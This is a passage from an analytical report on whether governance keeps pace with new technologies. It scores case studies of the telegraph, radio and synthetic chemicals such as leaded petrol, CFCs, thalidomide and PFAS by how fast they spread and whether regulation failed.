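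Britain nationalised its telegraphs, which moved the monopoly from private companies to the state. Parliament authorised the purchase in 1868 and created a state monopoly in 1869, and the Post Office took over in 1870. Supporters expected better service and a handsome profit for taxpayers. Webb's *Development of the Telephone in Europe* argues in its opening pages that the telephone's troubles began with this purchase, and that government policy then deprived the public of much of the telephone's benefit. That account is partisan, but the government did have an incentive to hold the telephone back, because it stood to lose money if people telephoned instead of sending telegrams.

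American politicians proposed a government telegraph too, but Western Union defeated the proposals. Under Associated Press rules, members could shut out competitors until 1945, a century after Morse's line, when the Supreme Court ruled against the practice. Market power explains this better than speed does. Wires were expensive to build, and a network that reached every town was worth more to customers than several that did not, so one company would probably have dominated even if the lines had spread more slowly. Speed mattered in one respect, because once readers expected the day's news, a newspaper that could not get it by wire was in serious trouble.

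### Early rules for messages across borders

On 1 September 1858, the day the first Atlantic cable died, the New York Times' *A Telegraphic Bureau* complained that the American government could use it only under British surveillance. It called for a treaty letting each government appoint its own operators. This was a good prediction. Telegrams passed over commercial cables and through other countries, and governments routinely collected copies. During the First World War, British intelligence read American diplomatic messages as well as German ones, including the 1917 telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain could do this because it controlled so many cables, and slower messages on the same cables would have been just as easy to copy.

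Law kept up with international telegraphy on the practical matters where governments all gained from agreement. In 1865 twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris to agree common rules and charges, so that a message could cross several countries without a separate bargain at each frontier. This was 21 years after Morse's line opened and a year before the Atlantic cable worked, when most of the world's telegraph lines had yet to be built. The union did not stop states from spying on one another's telegrams, and its members had little wish to give up the practice. It survives as the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

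### July 1914

The most serious charge against the telegraph is that it helped start the First World War. The historian Stephen Kern argued this in a book on how technology changed people's experience of time, which Rahe reviews in *The Culture of Time and Space, 1880-1918*. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) gives one version of the argument, that diplomats used to working slowly could not cope with the volume and speed of messages. On 29 and 30 July 1914, telegrams between Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia crossed on the way, so each man was replying to a position the other had already changed. Nickles argues more broadly in *Under the Wire* that faster disputes encouraged more emotional decisions and gave a belligerent public more influence over them.

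Earlier crises offer some support. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. There was no working Atlantic cable, so both governments had weeks to calm down, and the Americans let the envoys go. In July 1870 France and Prussia went from a diplomatic quarrel to war within days. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* suggests that the slower procedures of the past might still have resolved the quarrel. But the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck had deliberately published a shortened telegram that made the exchange sound like an insult. Slow messages could also be dangerous. The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, the same week that the British government announced it would suspend the trade restrictions that Americans most resented.

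The timing in 1914 does not fit the argument well. A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the Austrian heir, Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June, and Austria-Hungary did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July, more than three weeks later. Steury concludes that "speed certainly was not the issue". The ultimatum gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. According to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, Austria-Hungary chose that deadline and refused to extend it because it was determined to avoid a compromise. It could have allowed more time if it had wanted to, however fast its telegrams travelled.

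Military plans explain the haste of the last week. Germany intended to defeat France before Russia could finish assembling its army, so once Russia mobilised, German generals counted every day of talks as a loss. Governments expected this kind of race. A 1912 newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes states secretly organising their forces while "politely-worded messages" passed between them. The crossed telegrams may even have helped peace for a day. The Tsar called off general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July after a message from the Kaiser, and his ministers and generals needed until the next afternoon to change his mind.

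The evidence on public opinion is also weaker than Nickles's argument requires. 1914-1918-online's *The Media's Responsibility for Crises and Conflicts in the Age of Imperialism* cites research on French provincial newspapers that found enthusiasm for war was not the main feeling before the soldiers left. Historians still disagree about whether German policy, a breakdown of the international system or bad diplomacy caused the war, as Reviews in History's *July Crisis* explains. Fast telegrams could have made bad diplomacy worse. They also carried the mobilisation orders, so the military explanation does not entirely rule out the telegraph as a cause. But people who wanted to move fast set the deadlines and made the war plans, and those deadlines and plans are enough to explain the outcome.

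### Scoring the telegraph

The telegraph monopoly harmed customers and excluded newspapers, but nobody seems to have shown a loss near 0.1% of a year's national output, the threshold for a score of 1. The telegraph therefore scores 0 unless it helped cause the First World War. The war killed about ten million soldiers, so attributing even a tiny share of those deaths to the telegraph would change its score.

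| Share of military deaths attributed to the telegraph | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1% or more | 100,000 or more | 3 |

Anyone who thinks the telegraph deserves even 1% of the blame for the war must therefore give it the highest score, 3. If Kern is right, the failure would be an overrun, because events moved faster than anyone could react. There is also a case for calling it neglect, since Britain and Russia had defused a crisis in 1904 by sending it to an international inquiry, and the Tsar proposed referring the dispute with Serbia to The Hague on 29 July 1914. The main score stays at 0 because war plans and policy explain the war without the telegraph, but any result that depends on this case should also be checked with a score of 3.

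The telegraph shared a growth curve with American railways, with a growth duration of 55 years. Contemporaries warned about its speed, but they mostly meant the speed of its messages. There was no governance failure, so the telegraph scores 0 for severity. If it were held partly responsible for the outbreak of war in 1914, it would count as a failure by overrun and score 3.

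## Radio, 1912 to 1994

Radio began as a telegraph without wires. In the late 1890s Guglielmo Marconi's company started selling equipment that sent Morse code between ships and the shore. It raised the same hopes as the Atlantic cable, and in 1899 the New York Times wrote that nothing did more for mutual understanding than "cheap, speedy, and convenient communication" (Price, 2001, *The Newness of New Technology*). But anyone in range with a receiver could listen, which was a nuisance for private messages and an advantage for entertainment. Regular American broadcasting is usually dated to November 1920, when the station KDKA in Pittsburgh read out the presidential election results.

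About 10% of American homes had a radio in 1925. The federal census found radios in 40% of homes in 1930 and 83% in 1940, and the share levelled off at about 96% by 1950. Radio reached 90% of that final level, or about 86% of homes, in about 1943, so its growth duration, counted from 1925, was about 18 years. A logistic curve drawn through the census figures for 1930 and 1940 gives 20 years. By either estimate, radio spread nearly three times as fast as American railways and telegraph lines.

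Some people did worry about how fast radio was spreading. In February 1922 Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, told a radio conference that Americans owned at least 600,000 receivers, up from fewer than 50,000 a year before, and that the public wanted more regulation. In 1936 the educator Azriel Eisenberg wrote that listening had spread rapidly among children and was changing how they behaved. Politicians worried more about who would own the stations. Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that Germany's interior minister, Karl Jarres, raised a similar fear in 1924. He proposed government control, which later made matters worse.

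### The panic of 1938

The most famous evidence of radio's power over its listeners is weak. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly as news bulletins. Newspapers reported a nationwide panic the next day. But a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening found that only about 2% were listening, and most of those listeners knew it was fiction, according to the Library of Congress (2016). About 27 million American homes had radios, so 2% is about 540,000 homes, or about 1.6 million people if three were listening in each.

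In a 1940 book, the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave a much higher estimate of about six million listeners, of whom at least 1.2 million were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited". Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* points out that he never defined those words, and a good thriller can excite listeners without making them panic. Even on his figures, most of the audience stayed calm. The historian Michael Socolow told WNYC Studios that nobody has accurate numbers, though a CBS survey the next morning also found few listeners.

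According to Poynter's summary, Socolow and Jefferson Pooley argue that newspapers were losing business to radio and so had a reason to make it look irresponsible. In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013), they add that later researchers remembered Cantril's book partly because of a bitter quarrel over who deserved credit for it. Some listeners were certainly frightened, but the reported mass panic did not happen.

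### Interference

Interference between stations was a real problem. A receiver selects a station by its frequency, the number of times a second that its wave rises and falls. If two stations use the same frequency, their waves combine at the aerial, and turning the dial cannot separate them. If the frequencies differ slightly, the receiver produces a whistle with a frequency equal to the difference. Stations at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 cycles a second produce a steady tone of 1,000 cycles a second, about two octaves above middle C.

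A station can spoil reception much farther away than it can entertain anyone. The strength of a radio wave falls roughly in proportion to distance, and American engineering rules later required the wanted signal to be 20 times as strong as a rival on the same frequency. If two equally powerful stations are at distances *d* and *D* from a listener, the nearer one is clear only if

*D* / *d* ≥ 20.

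Someone living 10 miles from a station therefore needs the rival to be at least 200 miles away. During the day, the ground absorbs some of the distant signal, which reduces interference. At night, the upper atmosphere reflects the signal back to earth, so it can travel hundreds of miles farther. A station owner who raises the power gains listeners, and the people who lose their programmes are mostly other stations' listeners.

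Congress had passed a Radio Act in 1912, a few months after the *Titanic* sank. The act required a licence to transmit, but Congress wrote it with ships and Morse code in mind. The Commerce Department used it to assign frequencies to broadcasters on a first come, first served basis. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute that Hoover founded, owners could buy and sell these assignments much like property.

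The arrangement was informal, but the department enforced it. When officials closed the station of the Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson for straying from its frequency, she telegraphed Hoover that he could not expect the Almighty to abide by his "wave length nonsense", according to slides from a talk at the Hudson Institute (2015). She then went back to her assigned frequency, according to Clemson University.

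Federal regulation of American radio collapsed in 1926. Zenith, a radio manufacturer with a station in Chicago, had moved to a frequency reserved for Canada, and a federal court ruled that the Department of Commerce had no power to stop it. The Hoover Institution recounts that Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, announced he would give up the department's powers rather than appeal. Enforcement ended on 9 July. Over the next seven and a half months, almost 200 new stations opened, while existing ones changed frequency or raised their power as they liked. In February 1927 President Coolidge signed a new Radio Act. It created a commission that could refuse licences, required it to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and barred broadcasters from owning their frequencies.

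### Was it market chaos?

In the standard account, these months showed that broadcasting could not work without close government control. The Supreme Court wrote in 1943, "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." The economist Ronald Coase disagreed in 1959. He argued that land would be just as chaotic if anyone could build anywhere, and that the usual answer is to give people property rights that they can trade. The government could auction frequencies and leave courts to settle disputes over interference.

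Coase thought Congress had misunderstood the economics. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argues that Congress understood the economics well enough. In his account, the large stations wanted protection from new competitors and officials wanted influence over what stations broadcast, so both preferred licences to property rights. He also argues that Hoover let the disorder grow because it increased demand for a new law.

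Hazlett has some good evidence that politicians wanted to keep control of radio. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer, the Oak Leaves station, because the *Tribune* had used its frequency first and built an audience there. Three weeks later Congress required every licence holder to sign away any claim to own a frequency. Hoover complained in his memoirs that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system we had created". Congress's later delay also suggests a wish to keep control. It did not authorise auctions until 1993, 34 years after Coase's article, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

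None of this proves that Hoover wanted disorder. He had been asking for a new law since 1922, and the Justice Department advised him in July 1926 that the Zenith court was right. Property rights would also have been hard to enforce, since a court in Illinois could not easily command a station in another state whose signal reached Chicago at night. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls the supposed superiority of property rights a myth that ignores the constraints decision-makers faced at the time.

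The order of events matters more to the pacing problem than Hoover's motives do. The law was out of date, since Congress had written it eight years before broadcasting began. Yet the Commerce Department kept tolerable order while the number of homes with radios grew from almost none to about four million. The disorder came within weeks of a legal decision, and Congress closed the resulting gap in the law in less than eight months.

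### Germany, 1929 to 1933

The other fear was propaganda, and Germany is a useful test of it because control of its radio changed hands while the country still held elections. Listening grew even faster there at first, from 16,000 subscribers in May 1924 to more than 460,000 that December and almost five million by the end of 1933.

The democratic governments of the Weimar Republic gradually brought radio under state control. In the mid-1920s they bought a majority of the company that supplied political news, then banned party politics from the air. In 1929, when nationalists forced a referendum against paying war reparations, ministers began to use the radio to defend the government. They kept the Nazis and Communists off the air almost entirely. In the second half of 1932 the interior ministry took over the regional stations and ordered a daily "Government Hour". Hitler became chancellor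 on 30 January 1933 and took charge of the whole system. He had never spoken on the radio before, but he gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election.

Adena and colleagues calculated the signal strength in 958 districts from each transmitter's power and the terrain around it. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception.

| Election | Who controlled political broadcasts | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio | Effect of radio |
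|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% | −4.1 points |
| March 1933 | Hitler's government | 43.9% | 41.0% | +2.9 points |

Radio had no such effect on votes held before it carried political news, so the results are unlikely to reflect only lasting differences between districts. The 1933 estimate is harder to interpret because the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents during those five weeks, and the violence may have been worse in cities, where reception was better.

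Hitler's nationalist allies won 8%, which gave the coalition 51.9% of the vote. Without the 2.9 points that radio added, the coalition would have had about 49%, short of a majority, if the allies' share had stayed the same. Other events also helped Hitler become dictator. An emergency decree had already suspended most civil liberties, the Communist leaders were in prison, and the Catholic Centre Party voted for the law that let Hitler rule by decree.

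The effect of later propaganda depended on the audience. Better radio reception was associated with more deportations and more hostile letters to a Nazi newspaper where anti-Semitism had deep roots, such as in towns that had attacked their Jews during the Black Death, but with fewer of both in places with little history of anti-Semitism.

The German state already controlled radio closely when Hitler became chancellor in 1933, and he took over that control along with the police, so it is misleading to describe this as a failure to control radio. Britain had a better safeguard, having put broadcasting under a chartered corporation in 1927, at some distance from ministers. But a government that suspended civil liberties within a month would hardly have respected a charter. Slower adoption of radio might have reduced Hitler's audience in 1933, although by the same estimates it would also have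 raised the Nazi vote in 1930.

### Father Coughlin

The best-known radio demagogue in the United States was Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan who had about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. He first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him, and his broadcasts became increasingly anti-Semitic and sympathetic to fascism. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) compares places where terrain made the radio signal stronger or weaker, and finds that exposure to the broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's vote in 1936, especially among Catholics. In an earlier version of the study, the drop was about two percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between places) of extra exposure, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*.

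Roosevelt still won 61% of the vote, so an effect several times larger would not have changed the result. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that discouraged stations from selling time to controversial speakers, and Coughlin left the air the following year. Private broadcasters stopped him, but they could have used the same power to silence someone with a better cause.

### Rwanda, 1994

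Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. It sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of victims. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

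*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the station's effect on participation in the violence. Rwanda is so hilly that one village can receive a signal while its neighbour, behind a ridge, cannot. The study compares each of 1,065 villages with others in its district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitters. It measures participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised, mostly militia violence and 432,000 for individual violence.

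A village with full reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so a more realistic comparison is a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage, which raised participation by 12–13%. Militia violence also rose in villages within 10 kilometres of those with reception. By the study's estimate, RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, rather than access to radio.

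Other researchers doubt the effect was so large. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus finds that the killing began early in many areas that the station probably did not reach. He concludes that the station's effect was "marginal but real", mainly in coordinating leaders and provoking particular attacks around the capital.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that having reception is not the same as listening. Studies of Zambia and Kenya found that people carried portable radios to work, including to the fields, and Danning suggests that Rwandans may have done the same. There is direct evidence that Rwandans without a radio listened at other people's houses and that some listeners passed on what they heard. The census found radios in 34% of households, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had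 reception. Danning also repeated the analysis without the reception data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% when reception was included. He adds that Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between radio and the level of killing when she compared communes, the districts above the village. Danning wrote the article while working for a free-speech organisation, which has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the calculation.

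These criticisms weaken the estimate but don't refute it. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts elsewhere, their villages would look more like those with good reception, which would usually hide an effect rather than create one. A factor can also have a real effect and still add little to a prediction, especially when, as here, half the villages had reception in a tenth of their area or less. The spillover between villages is the least certain part of the estimate, accounting for about 16,000 of the 51,000 participants with a wide margin of error. The 10% figure is one plausible estimate, but the true effect could well be smaller.

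Novelty and fast adoption cannot explain what happened in Rwanda. The genocide came 74 years after American broadcasting began, and only about a third of Rwandan households owned a radio. The station RTLM was new and quickly became popular, but the authorities had time to understand it. One of its founders had run the agency that regulated the media, and the president was among its strongest backers. Once the killing started, the station spoke for the new government.

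Foreign governments could have acted against the Rwandan radio station RTLM. The Genocide Convention of 1948 had made public incitement to genocide a crime, and governments had jammed one another's broadcasts since the 1930s. In May 1994 American defence officials considered jamming RTLM from an aircraft but advised against it, partly because it would cost about $8,500 an hour.

### Scoring radio

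Interference scores 1 because existing controls did not prevent a nationwide breakdown of radio service in 1926–27. The losses were mostly disrupted evening listening and lost advertising, and nobody seems to have shown that they were larger.

The score for propaganda is based on deaths in Rwanda. Estimates of the death toll there range from 500,000 to a million, with a midpoint of 750,000. If deaths were proportional to participation, the 10% share that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to radio would amount to 75,000 deaths, which gives a score of 2. Any share between about 0.14% and 13% gives the same score, so it would not change if the true effect was a tenth of that estimate, or if jamming would have prevented only part of it. Both the danger and the remedies were public by 1948, so the cutoff is 1953 and the failure counts as neglect. The score excludes Germany because no study estimates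 how many deaths radio caused there. If radio was responsible for even 2% of the murders of six million Jews, propaganda would score 3.

Radio had a growth duration of 18 years. In the case of interference, contemporaries warned about how fast radio was spreading, and governance did not fail. The severity score is 1. In the case of propaganda, they warned about who would control the stations rather than about speed, and governance failed through neglect. The severity score is 2.

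## Synthetic chemicals, from poison gas to PFAS

Unlike radio, which is a single technology with a single growth curve, synthetic chemicals are a very mixed group. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Jahnke, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts the number registered worldwide for production and use at more than 350,000. Some kill within minutes and others do no visible harm for decades, so an average for the whole group would mean little. It is more useful to follow five cases separately: chlorine, leaded petrol and thalidomide, which each involve one substance, and CFCs and PFAS, which are families of related substances.

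| Chemical | First sale or use | First credible warning | First binding control | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine as a weapon | April 1915 | 1899 | 1899 | 1918 in that war, but Syrian forces used it again from 2014 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–23 | 1925 | Early 1970s (first lasting national limits) | 2021 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978 (US aerosols), 1987 treaty | 2010, apart from small exemptions and illegal production |
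| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1960 (nerve damage), 1961 (birth defects) | 1938 in the US, none in West Germany | 1961 as a sedative |
| PFAS | 1940s | 1970 inside the companies, 1972 in print | 2006 (EU, one compound) | Still in use |

### Chlorine gas, 1915

A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 barred Germany, France and other states from firing projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it over French and Canadian units. They fired no projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept to the declaration's wording, but this was a weak defence because a 1907 Hague agreement had banned poison in general.

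The weapon spread fast. Britain used chlorine at Loos in September, five months after Ypres. Defences came sooner. British troops had cotton-wool pads by 3 May and a respirator designed by the physiologist John Scott Haldane later that month. Surprise had helped the Germans capture much of the ground around Ypres, but gas lost most of its value for winning ground once both sides had protection. In December the German army turned to the deadlier phosgene.

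Historians usually put gas deaths for the whole war at about 90,000, most of them from phosgene. Chlorine probably killed several thousand people, which gives a score of 2, as would the total for all gases. The failure counts as neglect because governments had known the danger and agreed on a ban 16 years earlier, though the term understates the deliberate evasion of a treaty. Anyone who thinks an untested treaty was never a workable remedy would call the failure an overrun instead.

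### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors and its partners began selling tetraethyl lead, which stops fuel from igniting at the wrong moment in an engine. In October 1924 it poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Four-fifths of those affected had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

The following April Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, clearly predicted the pacing problem with leaded petrol. He told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He expected the poisoning to go unnoticed because doctors knew the symptoms of swallowed lead, but 999 out of 1,000 would miss the condition in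 a patient who had inhaled it (*Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*).

The US Public Health Service held a conference on leaded petrol on 20 May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee of experts then examined about 250 men over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban but recommended longer studies, which the government never paid for. Sales resumed in 1926. Robert Kehoe, whose work the lead industry funded, did most of the later research. By 1936 about nine-tenths of American petrol contained lead. Motorists could first buy leaded petrol in 1923, so its growth in the United States took at most 13 years and probably about ten.

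Henderson was therefore right about the speed, but fast growth doesn't explain why lead stayed in American petrol for decades after 1936. On 23 February 1972, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its first health-based limit on lead in petrol. Even then, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. World use of leaded petrol peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

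The case for calling leaded petrol neglect is stronger than the case for calling it an overrun. Lead was a known poison that had already killed workers, and refiners could have used alcohol or benzol to prevent knocking. The case for an overrun is that few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead before the late 1960s, so nobody could prove that ordinary people were being poisoned, and by then American cars had already burned most of the lead they would ever burn. But proof was missing largely because the government had decided not to look for it. If 1925 is the date when both the danger and a remedy were known, the cutoff is 1930, and nearly all the harm came later. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes the early deaths of millions of people to lead in petrol, which gives a score of 3.

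### CFCs

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could kill a household. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a great improvement because they neither poisoned people nor caught fire. Companies later used them in spray cans and foam. Kunnas (2022) points out in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”* that most people considered CFCs harmless until 1974.

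The chemists Mario Molina and Frank Rowland showed that year that the stability of CFCs could make them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), the gas that protects life from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

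The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Two years earlier, the biochemist Goldman had warned more generally that the stability and growing use of carbon–fluorine compounds made them "at least a potential threat to the environment" (quoted in Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*).

Manufacturers reported making roughly 40,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1950 and 810,000 tonnes at the peak in 1974. Output passed a tenth of that peak in about 1955 and nine-tenths in about 1973, so the growth duration was 18 years, the same as for American radio. CFCs had been used on a small scale for a quarter of a century before this growth, but nobody learned anything about their effect on ozone from that use.

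Slower growth would have helped less than one might expect. If output had been the same in 1955 but had then taken 36 years instead of 18 to approach the same ceiling along a logistic curve, companies would still have made about 60% as much by 1974. The visible damage would also have come later, and even at the actual pace of growth, British scientists did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985. When harm takes a long time to appear, even a slowly growing technology can do great damage before anyone knows about it. The extra time that slow growth provides is useful only if someone is studying the right question.

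Governments then acted fairly quickly. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which showed that a remedy could work. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production. It took effect in 1989, 15 years after the warning.

If the remedy dates from 1978, the cutoff is 1983. By then, companies had made about two-thirds of all the main CFCs ever produced, so the failure was an overrun. If the remedy dates from 1974, when other propellants were already available, the share falls to just over half, and the failure still counts as an overrun, but less securely. The score is 3 because the damage will last so long. According to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066. Some replacements for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and others break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent chemical in the PFAS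 family.

### Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. West Germany had no effective drug law, and customers could buy it without a prescription (*The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*). Thalidomide quickly became the most popular sleeping pill in Europe, according to the biographical article *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, and companies sold it in 46 countries. They advertised it as completely safe, and some doctors gave free samples to pregnant women with morning sickness (*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

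The drug stops an embryo's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it within a window of about two weeks early in pregnancy. The damage is obvious at birth, so the latency was less than nine months. Even so, doctors took about three years to find the cause. Each doctor saw only a few cases, and at first some blamed heredity or radiation from nuclear tests. The German geneticist Widukind Lenz made the connection in November 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month. By then it had harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide.

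In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence was weak and kept asking for more. At the end of the year, the doctor Leslie Florence reported in the *British Medical Journal* that long-term users had tingling and coldness in their hands and feet (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). The FDA withheld approval because of this nerve damage (*Thalidomide-Revisited*) and had still not approved the drug 14 months after the application, when Lenz identified the birth defects.

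| | West Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 1960 | About 55 million | About 180 million |
| Evidence of safety required before sale | No | Yes |
| Children harmed | About 5,000 | 17 known |
| Children harmed at the West German rate | – | About 16,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the two countries had different birth rates and prescribing habits. But those differences could hardly account for a nearly thousandfold gap.

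Luck also helped the United States escape. The law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and a less stubborn reviewer might not have. The law also didn't require tests in pregnancy. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage, and nobody at the FDA had predicted the birth defects. Delay still worked because thalidomide's harm became apparent within months, but the same 14 months would have made almost no difference with CFCs.

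Thalidomide spread fast in West Germany but barely spread at all in the United States during the same years. This difference complicates any test of the pacing problem because it shows that diffusion speed is partly a result of regulation. If strict rules slow some dangerous technologies, those technologies may never appear in a list of fast ones or a list of failures.

The thalidomide failure was an overrun, because nobody knew the drug endangered embryos until the month Grünenthal withdrew it. West Germany could have copied the American law years earlier, so its lack of one was a kind of neglect, but the dating rule is based on when people knew of the particular harm. Ten permanent injuries count as one death, so 10,000 injured children count as 1,000 deaths, just enough for a score of 2. Many of the children died young, which puts the total safely above the threshold. Thalidomide's use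 did not end entirely, because in 1965 a doctor found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy (*Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*).

### PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are a family of thousands of chemicals with carbon–fluorine bonds so strong that they hardly break down in nature. Manufacturers began making them in the 1940s and have used them in non-stick pans, rainwear, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two best known are PFOA, also called C8, and PFOS.

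Internal documents show that the manufacturers DuPont and 3M knew by 1970 that C8 was "highly toxic" when inhaled, according to *The Devil they Knew*. During the 1970s, 3M's researchers found PFOS and PFOA in fish (*Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*). In 1981 DuPont moved women of childbearing age away from C8. That year it also learned that some pregnant workers had miscarried and others had given birth to children with defects already seen in animal tests. Medical journals first reported birth defects from PFAS more than thirty years after the industry knew of them. PFOA had been on the market for 75 years before cancer experts officially classified it as a human carcinogen, as Scheringer and colleagues note.

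In 2000, after its chemicals had turned up in human blood around the world, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. The European Union restricted PFOS in 2006, but other PFAS took its place. Scheringer and colleagues summarise four reasons that Foss Hansen and co-authors gave in 2024 for the lack of effective action:

- Authorities relied for a long time on voluntary measures by industry.
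- They regulated the chemicals one at a time and had no accepted way to apply findings about a few of them to the rest.
- They concentrated on "significant risks", which appear only after long and heavy use.
- By the time the risks were clear, many products depended on PFAS.

Only the last of these is much like Collingridge's entrenchment, and PFAS had half a century to become entrenched. The others concern how governments chose to regulate and would have caused delay at almost any rate of growth.

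In late 2026, the European Union was still considering a restriction on around 14,000 PFAS, the broadest it has ever proposed for chemicals (CMS, *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*). Its chemicals agency finished evaluating the proposal on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*), so the evaluation alone took longer than the dating rule's five-year allowance. The law is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Existing limits are also poorly enforced. A third of member states do not check whether companies obey the PFAS restrictions in chemicals law, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

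The United States may relax its limits on PFAS in drinking water. In April 2024 the EPA limited PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each and set limits for some other PFAS. In May 2026 it proposed removing the limits on three of those other PFAS and on certain mixtures. It also proposed giving water suppliers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

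PFAS are hard to classify because the dating rule and the definition of an overrun lead to different classifications. The public learned of the danger in about 2000, which puts the cutoff at 2005. Companies had made most of the PFOS and PFOA by then, which suggests an overrun. But the definition depends on whether anyone could have acted sooner, and the manufacturers could have done so in the 1970s. Neglect is the better description, though any result that depends on this case should also be checked with PFAS classified as an overrun. Secrecy delayed the public's knowledge by about thirty years, and slower sales would not have made the companies publish their findings. PFAS score 3 because they have contaminated water and wildlife around the world and no known measure could remove them within fifty years.

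### Do companies make chemicals faster than anyone can assess them?

These cases provide little evidence about the chemical industry as a whole, which is the subject of a broader version of the pacing problem. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson wrote that almost 500 new chemicals came into use each year in the United States alone, and called the figure "staggering". Two groups of researchers have since tried to quantify this worry.

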